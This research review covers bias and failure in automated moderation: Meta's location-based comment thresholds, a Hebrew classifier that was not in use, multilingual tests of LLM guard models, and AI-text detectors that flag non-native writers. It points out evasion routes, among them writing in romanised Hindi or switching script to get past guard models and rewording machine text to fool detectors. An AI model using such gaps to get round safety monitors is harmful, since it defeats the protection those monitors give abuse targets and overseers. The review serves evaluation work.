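*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023), a post by one of the Journal's reporters, describes the same sequence. Meta turned up its filters, hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, and Meta turned the filters up again "but only there". The figures all come from the Journal, but Meta later confirmed to the BBC that it had moderated Palestinian comments more strictly, and called this a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content" from the territories. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* also quotes an engineer who had worried internally about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

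Meta's threshold depended on where a comment came from, so the same comment with the same score could stay visible if it came from Lebanon and be hidden if it came from Gaza. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 80% implies that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a violation. At the 40% threshold for Lebanon it is two-thirds as bad, and at the 25% threshold for Palestinian comments it is a third as bad. On that assumption, Meta gave a harmless Palestinian comment half the weight of a harmless Lebanese one.

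Meta's explanation suggests a more charitable reading. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's story, says that the 40% threshold worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. A spokesperson said that more of the Palestinian comments broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to match the results elsewhere. If the classifier ignored location and the odds of a violation were twice as high in the Palestinian territories, a score of 25% there would mean the same real probability as a score of 40% in the other four countries. This is the 10% rule from the two-language example, with location in place of language.

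However, matching results could mean the much stricter aim of leaving equally few violating comments visible in every region. The region with more violations would then need a lower miss rate, which produces far more false positives than the 10% rule does. In the two-language example, suppose the threshold for language A stays at 2.87 and missed attacks must be as rare in B as in A. Because attacks are ten times as common in B, its miss rate has to fall from 45% to about 4.5%, which requires a threshold of 1.30. The monitor then flags nearly 10% of harmless messages in B, about nine times as many as under the 10% rule.

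Both readings treat the scores as accurate, but BSR had warned that Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. Meta therefore seems to have set its lowest threshold where its scores were least reliable. If Meta also used the classifier to estimate how many Palestinian comments broke the rules, some of the surge it was reacting to may have been classifier errors.

### The cost in wrongful removals

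Hiding a comment is milder than removing it, since the comment moves to the bottom of the list and can still be read with a click. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes several plainly harmless comments that Instagram hid, none of which referred to Hamas or any other banned group. Meta said that it had no special policy on the flag and hid it only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. A classifier that had learned to associate the flag with violations would produce this kind of error, and a lower threshold for hiding comments would produce more of them, but the article doesn't establish that either was the cause.

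The best-documented removal is the video in the Al-Shifa case, which showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's classifier removed it from Instagram and an automated system rejected the user's appeal, so no human looked at it until the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta then restored it with a warning screen. The Board suggested that the lowered threshold may have contributed to the removal, but Meta's classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the old threshold might well have caught it too. The bigger failure was that the system apparently couldn't apply a warning screen to graphic footage posted to condemn violence.

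The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary and proportionate restrictions, but not that safety justified erring towards removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had softened the policy by withholding strikes when its systems automatically removed copies of videos it had already banned. The Board considered this helpful but not enough.

There is no good estimate of the total harm. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship and says they are not necessarily representative. The cases came from over 60 countries, so thresholds that applied only in one region can't explain all of them.

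The BBC compared engagement with news organizations' Facebook pages in the years before and after the October 7 attack. It fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets, rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones and roughly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, so the Arabic language alone can't explain the fall. But engagement is a poor measure of moderation, and Palestinian newsrooms were working in a war that had killed at least 137 journalists. Meta's explanation was that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. It also said it had already reversed the policies it introduced at the start of the war, but did not say when.

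### A Hebrew classifier with too little data

By the time BSR's review came out, Meta had launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that the classifier should significantly improve the company's ability to handle surges of violating content. In September 2023, Meta marked the recommendation to develop working Hebrew classifiers as "Complete" (Meta, 2023).

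The surge came a few weeks later. The Journal, as quoted by The Intercept, reported that Meta had internally admitted to not using the classifier on Instagram comments, because the classifier didn't have enough data to work properly. Lowering a threshold does nothing if no classifier is producing scores, so a policy that covered all languages equally on paper may have had much less effect on hostile comments in Hebrew.

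Some Hebrew comments may still have gone through automatic checks. Meta says it also uses classifiers that work in any language (*Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). This could partly explain why the 40% threshold reportedly worked in Israel, where many people also write in Arabic.

In its response to BSR, Meta (2022) had reasonably attributed the difficulty to a shortage of text, since classifiers need large amounts of it and less widely spoken languages supply less. But the shortage may also have sustained itself through a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. A classifier that isn't running finds no violations, so reviewers see fewer examples to label.

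The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh tested Meta's advertising checks in November 2023. It submitted 19 advertisements in Hebrew and Arabic that openly broke the rules, including calls to kill Palestinian civilians, and planned to withdraw them before they ran. The Intercept's *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist* (2023) reports that Facebook approved every one. Because the Arabic versions were approved too, the test isn't evidence of a gap between the languages, though it is often relevant to complaints about the Hebrew classifier. It is also unclear whether Meta uses its hostile speech classifiers on advertisements. A spokesperson said that the approvals were mistakes and that Meta can review advertisements again after they start running.

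### Measuring accuracy in Hebrew

The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024) summarises an August 2024 Guardian report based on internal documents and an interview with a former Meta employee. Meta had a system in which human experts checked the precision of its moderation decisions in many languages. According to the documents, scoring was "unfeasible" for some decisions on Hebrew content because there was no translation. The former employee said that Meta reviewed Hebrew "ad hoc" because it had never added the language to the system.

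This is hard to reconcile with Meta's 2023 statement that its accuracy checks extend across "all markets and policy areas". Both could be literally true if Meta counts informal reviews as checks, but informal reviews would be a poor basis for comparing accuracy in Hebrew and Arabic.

The main complaint about Hebrew was that violating posts stayed up, which even a complete precision score would not have measured. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so it accounts only for posts that were removed. A classifier that removed only the ten most blatant posts in a month could have perfect precision and still miss thousands of violations. Finding the miss rate requires checking posts that the system left up, and BSR noted that Meta had no specific metric for missed violations in any language.

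In an October 2024 letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society groups called on Meta to release its Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations it catches). The groups say that Meta still removes too much content about Palestine while hostile speech in Hebrew is "running rampant", including direct incitement to genocide by Israeli officials. They acknowledge that Meta has made important improvements but say that its updates offer little evidence that the changes work.

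### What Meta changed by 2025

Meta's defence rests partly on BSR's finding that there was no intentional bias. It told the BBC that any suggestion that it deliberately suppresses a particular voice is "unequivocally false". But the groups complain mostly about effects, and BSR's finding of unintentional bias supports that complaint. A threshold chosen by location is also hard to classify as either intentional or unintentional bias. Meta deliberately treated commenters in the Palestinian territories differently, but its stated reason was the number of violations, not who the commenters were.

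The company addressed several of the causes. Meta (2024) reports that it added moderators and other resources for Hebrew after October 7 and narrowed its policy on dangerous organizations. Since January 2024 that policy has targeted "glorification" instead of the broader "praise", and Meta says it now leaves more room for discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. Meta still cannot remove a group from its list while the US government designates it as a terrorist organization, so the legal cause that BSR identified remains.

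In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, up from 10 the year before. Only two of the six additions are new. Meta had completed the other four by September 2022 and previously counted them under another heading. One recommendation, on disclosing government requests to remove content, is still in progress, and Meta will take no further action on the remaining four.

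The most useful addition is probably a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators who are likely to understand it. This should reduce wrongful removals by people, and it could also improve the classifier if Meta retrains it on those moderators' decisions. Meta expects fewer errors but gives no figures.

One of the abandoned recommendations was to track how much content attacks people for particular characteristics, as antisemitic and Islamophobic posts do. Meta cites limited resources and other priorities. Without this data, Meta will struggle to show whether its monitors protect Jews, Muslims and Arabs equally well, whatever language the attacks are in.

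### Whether hostile users exploited the gap

BSR's review, the Oversight Board's two decisions and the groups' letter contain no evidence that hostile users deliberately switched to Hebrew because Meta monitored it less. The closest account in BSR's review comes from interviewees, who described right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, to incite violence and coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis. BSR doesn't say whether they chose WhatsApp to avoid moderation.

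Switching to Hebrew would often have defeated the purpose for people trying to rouse Arabic speakers, because they would have lost most of their audience. People trying to rouse Hebrew speakers were already writing in the less monitored language, so the gap could harm the targets of their posts for years even if no one switched languages to exploit it. In October 2023, 7amleh told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew since the war began, and that all of it was still online.

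## Five moderation systems tested in eleven languages

BSR published no error rates for Meta's moderation in Arabic or Hebrew. Sabadin and colleagues measured false positives and misses for five openly licensed systems in eleven languages. They argue that the systems make both errors because they judge a message by its surface form (its words, spelling and script) instead of by what it does. Such a system flags harmless messages that look like abuse and misses abuse in an unfamiliar form.

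Earlier evidence for the two errors came mostly from different populations. False positives were best documented for dialects of English, and misses for languages with little training data. Because the two errors share a cause, Sabadin and colleagues infer that both fall on the same communities. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and they designed their test to check it.

### The test cases and the systems

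The cases come from two public test suites. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) consists of English cases for 29 tests, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people who work for organisations dealing with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, and eleven cover harmless statements that resemble it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) added 36,582 cases in ten more languages, which native speakers adapted from the English cases instead of translating them literally. The Arabic is Egyptian, and the Hindi is in Latin script, which many people use for informal Hindi online.

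Sabadin and colleagues used two parts of these suites. The harmless look-alikes (882 to 973 per language) include statements that quote hate to condemn it, denials of hateful claims, ordinary mentions of minorities and friendly swearing. The implicit hate (138 to 145 cases per language) contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, as in a statement that the writer would rather die than date a member of some group. The test is deliberately hard because the suspicious words are mostly in the harmless cases. A system that does badly on it may still catch ordinary abuse.

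The simplest of the five systems is HurtLex, a word list that its developers built largely by translating an Italian source into more than fifty languages. It flags any message that contains a listed word. The second is a toxicity classifier trained on labelled examples in fourteen languages, including eight of the eleven tested. The other three are guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. PolyGuard's developers trained it for 17, including all eleven in the test.

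In the table, FPR is the false positive rate on the look-alikes, and the miss rate is for implicit hate.

| System | English: FPR | English: miss rate | Arabic: FPR | Arabic: miss rate | Romanised Hindi: FPR | Romanised Hindi: miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
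| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard misses 63.4% of implicit hate, while the smaller one misses 49.7%. The larger model also flags fewer harmless cases, so much of the difference comes from the models' different thresholds for flagging. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the next table gives the AUC for ranking implicit hate above the look-alikes. The word list and the native speakers give only yes-or-no answers, so their figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases they catch and the share of harmless cases they pass.

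| | Average of the other nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A larger model is much better in nine languages and barely better than guessing in the other two. Lowering the threshold can't make up for that. If Qwen3Guard 8B's scores follow bell curves, it would have to flag about 85% of the harmless Arabic look-alikes to reduce its Arabic miss rate to 8.6%, its miss rate in English. This is a more extreme version of the earlier example in which the monitor read language B poorly.

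### Do the systems judge by form?

The native speakers in the table are the annotators who checked the suites when Röttger and colleagues built them. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system scores reliably lower than the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions are PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the annotators marked 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because AUC doesn't penalise a badly chosen threshold.

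Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still decide largely on form. The word list does so by design, and the small Qwen3Guard flags about 65% of the statements that condemn hate. But a system that understood no romanised Hindi would also have an AUC near 0.5, so a low AUC doesn't show that a system understands the language but reads it superficially. The harmless and hateful cases also aren't matched pairs, so a difference in tone between the two sets could raise or lower an AUC.

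The guard models were also used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, whereas the annotators had a specific definition of hate speech to follow.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much a mismatch like this can matter. Zhao and colleagues used rules from local regulations to generate harmful and harmless requests in 13 language settings. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 56% of the simplest harmful requests and 96% of those that hid the harm in official-sounding language. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, missed 6% and 28%. It's a different and larger model, so the rule probably explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues were also promoting their own guard model.

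Mismatched definitions probably lower the guard models' scores in every language. But they don't explain well why the same model under the same policy does much worse in Arabic than in English, even though native speakers score 0.86 on the Arabic cases.

Sabadin and colleagues also predict that a system that recognised behaviour, such as a request for secrecy or a demand for money, would perform more evenly across languages. They don't test this, because nobody has built suitable test sets. All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, which develops this kind of detection, and Sabadin founded and runs it. They tested none of its products and released their code and outputs, so the conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the prediction than for the error rates.

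### Why errors trade off in the simpler systems

For the word list, HurtLex, false positives and misses have a rank correlation of −0.91 across the eleven languages, so the languages with the most false positives tend to have the fewest misses. This is because HurtLex matches many English words and few Arabic ones, and it catches implicit hate mainly through words for groups, such as "gay" and "black", which also cause its false positives. Adding words therefore reduces misses but increases false positives. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back on the English list, misses fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but false positives rose from 52.7% to 70.2%.

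The correlation for the classifier is −0.73. The classifier barely distinguishes harmless look-alikes from implicit hate in any language, but its typical score for a look-alike ranges from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. It flags everything above 0.5 in every language. As a result, it flags 42% of the look-alikes and misses 54% of the implicit hate in French, compared with 58% and 25% in Portuguese.

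This has the same effect as giving Portuguese a higher prior, as the monitor did with language B in the two-language example. The classifier probably didn't learn this from a record of abuse in Portuguese, because its documentation doesn't list Portuguese among its training languages. A monitor can apparently treat a language as suspicious without relying on any recorded or real base rate.

The small Qwen3Guard shows no clear trade-off between misses and false positives (the correlation is −0.23, which could easily be chance with eleven languages). It flags 40% to 50% of the look-alikes in ten of the eleven languages, so its threshold is about equally strict in those ten. Its miss rate varies much more, from 15% in English to 72% in romanised Hindi, because it processes some languages better than others, and better processing reduces misses without adding false positives.

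### The language that looks best treated

The word list and all three guard models have their lowest false positive rates in Romanised Hindi. They also have their highest miss rates in Romanised Hindi (tied with Arabic for the word list). A company that published only false positive rates could claim to treat Hindi speakers most fairly, even though its monitor protected them least.

High precision can mislead in the same way. *SingGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on toxic prompts collected in many languages. About 95% of the model's flags were correct, but it missed 71% of the harmful prompts. The paper notes that several guard models achieve high precision outside English by flagging too little.

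The toxicity classifier misses only 18.6% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi, which Sabadin and colleagues take as evidence that it can process the language. But it also flags 57.7% of the harmless cases, so the miss rate alone makes it look better than it is. Its AUC of 0.64 is still the best of the five systems for Hindi.

A 2022 hate speech model that Röttger and colleagues trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese made the opposite error. It too performed worst in Hindi and Arabic, but it caught 85% of the implicit hate in Hindi and wrongly flagged 60% of positive statements about minorities. A system that performs poorly in a language may therefore wrongly flag harmless writers or fail to protect the targets of abuse.

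Hostile users who write in romanised Hindi already have an advantage against current guard models, without imitating anyone. A Hindi speaker who normally writes in Devanagari can also switch to romanised Hindi with almost no effort and keep most of the same readers, which wasn't true of someone switching from Arabic to Hebrew on Facebook.

### How large a gap luck can produce

In any table of languages one has to come last, even if the system serves them all equally. Suppose that ten languages all have a true error rate of 10%, and the test has 100 cases in each. The measured rates then vary by chance with a standard deviation of

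√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 3 percentage points.

The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. So even if there is no real difference between languages, the expected gap between the best- and worst-served is 9.2 points. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, the expected gap is still 4.6 points with 400 cases per language, and it rises to 11.1 points with twenty languages of 100 cases each.

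The usual bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't solve this. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so in their simulations the bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero. They recommend shuffling the outcomes among the languages thousands of times to see how large a gap appears by chance. For implicit hate the chance gap is large, because the suites generate many near-identical cases from only about 20 templates per language. Chance alone would produce a gap of 23.5 points in Qwen3Guard 8B's miss rates, but the observed gap is 68.6 points. Without Hindi, the expected chance gap is 20.1 points and the observed gap is 54.9, so the main result holds.

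The paper also claims that PolyGuard fails Arabic in both directions, since Arabic has its highest false positive rate and, excluding Hindi, its highest miss rate. The evidence that PolyGuard misses more in Arabic is good. But its false positive rates differ by only 12.3 points across the eleven languages, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6, so this isn't good evidence that it wrongly flags Arabic speakers more than others.

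The same arithmetic applies to a developer's own figures. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a test of its guard model on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The model missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English. With about 284 harmful answers in each language and an overall miss rate of about 7.5%, chance alone would produce a gap of less than six points. The weakness in Hindi is almost certainly real, and it remained even though the developers had created extra training data from failures on the same benchmark.

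The model made 1,482 false positives and only 360 misses, which the paper also describes as a tendency to over-flag. As the paper partly acknowledges, this gap reflects the base rate. Only 16.6% of the answers were harmful, so the model had far more chances to make a false positive than a miss. The false positive rate is about 6.1%, which is lower than the miss rate.

### Whether script or language is to blame

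The multilingual suite has no Hindi in Devanagari, so it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the script. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) compared scripts for Bangla, which about 250 million people speak. They tested three guard models on 1,351 harmful prompts in Bangla script, in Latin script, and in Bangla script with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu.

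| Guard model | Miss rate: Bangla script | Miss rate: mixed with another language | Miss rate: romanised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Romanising the prompts roughly doubled the miss rate for two of the models. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on romanised text, but it missed more than half of the prompts in every form. A language model romanised the prompts and nobody checked the output by hand, so odd spellings may have contributed to the misses.

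*IndicGuard* (2026) reported near parity between English and ten Indian languages, with F1 scores on user prompts of 0.891 for English and 0.879 for the Indian languages. That result is compatible with a 62.9% miss rate on romanised Bangla because, according to Kabir and colleagues, IndicGuard's data includes none. A claim to cover a language may apply to only one way of writing it.

Training data appears to be the main problem. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on Bangla script alone, and its F1 score was 87.2 on Bangla script but 39.4 on romanised text. Training on all three forms raised the romanised score to 84.4. The final version missed at most 1% of harmful prompts in any form, but it may just have learned to recognise complaints, because about 83% of the harmless test prompts were product complaints that the team had fitted into fixed templates.

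*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that if developers use other languages or scripts mainly to disguise harmful training examples, the language itself can become a spurious cue for harm. HaloGuard's training data therefore includes both harmless and harmful prompts in each of 46 languages.

### Arabic in other tests

Classifiers can also handle Egyptian Arabic when trained on the right data. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 16,836 prompts in six varieties of Arabic, and it reached an F1 score of 0.96 in Egyptian and 0.85 in Moroccan. But their test is much easier than HateCheck. A baseline that only counts words and strings of letters scored 0.93 overall, against 0.95 for the best model, and the hate speech category contains no harmless examples. The classifier might do far worse on harmless prompts that resemble hate speech.

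Translated tests can also make a system look better than it is. In *FanarGuard* (2025), a version of PolyGuard with a different base model averages 0.83 out of 1 on five public benchmarks translated into Arabic. PolyGuard's developers relied heavily on machine translation for their training data, so translated benchmarks resemble what the model has already seen. The benchmarks also cover more explicit harm than the cases that native speakers wrote for the multilingual HateCheck, on which PolyGuard's AUC was 0.59.

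Results for one variety of a language may not extend to the others. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic chatbots with 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional dialects. A chatbot's safety in standard Arabic didn't predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect.

### Do stronger models widen the gap?

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a general testing exercise, found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Sabadin and colleagues claim, more worryingly, that the gap grows as models improve. In their test, the difference between the best and worst AUC is 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

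*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) found contrary evidence. It built similar cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested twelve general language models on them. The four models with the best average F1 scores had gaps of 6.5 to 8.8 points between their best and worst languages, while the other eight had gaps of 9.2 to 20.2 points. Pangea, a multilingual model whose main training had left out Tagalog, had the largest gap. Further training on hate speech data, including Tagalog tweets, raised its Tagalog score from 54 to 68.

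These findings are compatible if improvement depends on whether a model has seen the language as people write it. A stronger model probably catches up in Thai or Tagalog once it has seen enough text, while performance on romanised Hindi can remain near chance at any of the model sizes tested so far. The strongest models in the Southeast Asian test still had trouble with statements that condemn or deny hate, so they seem to rely partly on surface wording even in languages they read well.

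### Real posts

The cases in the HateCheck suites are artificial. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took random samples of tweets from a single day, 240,000 in all, and had three people label each one. About 0.7% were hateful. The paper scored hate speech models by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. The models averaged 87.2% on the HateCheck suites and 9.4% on the real tweets.

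That drop exaggerates the problem. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the base rate, which is about 70% in the test suites and 0.7% on Twitter. Relative to random guessing, the models did better on the tweets than on the test suites. Still, a moderator who acted on every flag would remove a lot of harmless speech, much of it rude but not hateful.

The best model for each language averaged 23.1% in five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Base rates could explain some of this gap, since 1.0% of German tweets were hateful but only 0.3% of Indonesian ones. But they can't explain the results in Nigeria, where the rate was also 0.3% and an open model for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, while Google's Perspective scored 8.6%. Both scores are rough because the Nigerian sample contained only about 60 hateful tweets.

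## AI-text detectors and people writing in a second language

Moderation systems did worst in languages and scripts that were underrepresented in their training data, but the problems with AI-text detectors first appeared in English. These detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools, employers and publishers use them as monitors to catch people who pass off machine text as their own. A miss lets such a person through, while a false positive accuses an honest writer of cheating. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes editors who screen submissions with detectors, and writers who say they were falsely accused and don't know why.

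### Predictable wording as a cue

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text word by word and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a model gives the four words of "the food was good" probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/1,600, so the sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 1,600, or about 6.3. If the writer ends with "sublime" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of 1/400, the perplexity rises to 20, the same as if each word were one of 20 equally likely options.

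Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports averages for Czech that correspond to a perplexity of about 8.5 for text by GPT-4o and 27 for comparable human text. But people with a small English vocabulary also tend to use common words, such as "good" rather than "sublime", which lowers the perplexity of their writing. Their grammar mistakes raise it, because a model gives them low probability.

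Low perplexity is therefore a spurious cue. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a machine produces such wording than a person does. Smirnov (2026) points out in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that a detector based on perplexity alone estimates only how often a machine produces it. Both machines and careful learners are likely to write simple, correct English, so in a learner's essay it is weak evidence of machine writing.

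### The detectors of 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors, most of which relied on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The test set was 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the US ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

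To test whether vocabulary was the reason, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the essays' word choices. The rate at which detectors flagged the TOEFL essays as AI-written fell to 11.8% when ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and the rate for the US essays rose to 56.7% when it simplified theirs. These are not strictly false positive rates, because ChatGPT had edited every essay. That makes the TOEFL result more striking, since the detectors flagged fewer essays after a machine had contributed to them. But the US result is weaker, because the detectors may have picked up other traces of ChatGPT's editing.

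Relying on the same cue also made the detectors miss machine text. ChatGPT wrote 31 fake college application essays, and the detectors initially flagged up to 100% of them. After a second pass made the wording less predictable, they flagged at most 13%. For fake scientific abstracts, the maximum fell from 68% to 28%. Elaborate wording takes an attacker almost no effort to imitate, but a language learner may not be able to produce it without help.

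The two groups of writers weren't well matched. One group was taking a language test, and the other was children of about 13 or 14 answering different questions. The children's spelling mistakes may have raised the perplexity of their essays. Perplexity may also explain only part of the gap. Al Ali and colleagues measured the perplexity of the same essays with a newer model and published the averages and spreads. If the values follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 5.2% of the US essays would flag about 28% of the TOEFL essays, less than half the rate found in 2023. The difference in perplexity could be larger when measured with GPT-2, or the detectors could also have been reacting to something else.

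People still cite these figures as evidence about detectors in general. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a post by the founder of an education technology company, opens with the 91 essays.

### Larger collections with little or no bias

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) compared much better matched writers in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They analysed 7,462 applications to one US master's program in public policy, each with five essays, from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after. The detector GPTZero labelled almost none of the earlier essays as AI-written. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken TOEFL or IELTS, another English test.

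That result applies to fairly advanced writers. It also applies to a cautious use of the detector, since Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence labels. The company gave them free access to GPTZero. Their main results were similar with Pangram, another commercial detector.

In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. It had flagged almost nobody in either group before ChatGPT, so most of this gap probably reflects real use of AI. But the gap can still become a base-rate stereotype if a monitor uses nationality as its prior. These rates correspond to odds of about 2.3 to 1 for international applicants and 0.6 to 1 for domestic ones, so such a monitor would need only slightly more than a quarter as much evidence to flag an international applicant as to flag a domestic one.

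Nothing in the study suggests that GPTZero does this, but human readers could. The program didn't use detectors. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to guess which essays were AI-written, the staff had an AUC of only 0.70. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for quality. Removing detectors would therefore leave the decision to human readers, who are less accurate and just as capable of stereotyping.

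Yang Jiang, a researcher at ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, reports that detectors built by the ETS team identified ChatGPT essays in the GRE with close to 100% accuracy. With accuracy that high, there can't be a gap like the one in 2023 unless very few of the essays came from non-native speakers. But high accuracy is easier to achieve with a detector built for a single exam than with one that must handle any text.

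The plagiarism-detection company Turnitin replied to the 2023 study with figures for its own product. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends.

The language matters too. Al Ali and colleagues found that 450 Czech essays by learners had a typical perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for 450 by native pupils. They think the learners' mistakes raised perplexity more than their limited vocabulary lowered it, because Czech has so many word endings to get wrong. None of the three detectors tested was consistently biased against learners, although the comparison of advanced writers had only 29 essays per group. The best of the three, a commercial product called Plagramme, flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1%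 of the native pupils' essays, in samples of up to 100.

Al Ali and colleagues then ran Plagramme on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 21 of the TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the US ones. That is a big improvement on 61.2%, but the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity in these essays, so a detector can apparently stop relying on perplexity and still be biased. They couldn't identify the cause.

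### Where detectors stand in 2025 and 2026

Whether a study finds that detectors are still biased depends mostly on which detectors it includes. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and others in which essays by English learners were labelled machine-written more often across sixteen systems. Error rates vary widely between products even for ordinary writing. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of work by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detection mislabelled up to 78% of human text.

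Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before 2023. A detector based on perplexity alone flagged 99.8% of them. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compare a text's predictability with a baseline, flagged 25.2% and 0.0%. These rates are weak evidence about bias, because the study had no comparison group of native speakers. Park and colleagues also converted every detector's score to the same scale and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, which may be wrong for some.

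A detector can also have a false positive rate of zero because it hardly flags anything. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), researchers tuned Binoculars on machine text and essays by German and Spanish learners of English. Binoculars then averaged only 68% accuracy on the learners' writing. The researchers' own detector reached 82%, which would still be far too low to justify accusing anyone.

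The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, as available in June 2026, for both kinds of error. The human texts were 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 well-known authors. Three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the machine texts, first imitating a particular author and then answering a simple request on the same topic.

| Detector | False positive rate | Miss rate, simple request | Miss rate, imitated style |
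| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
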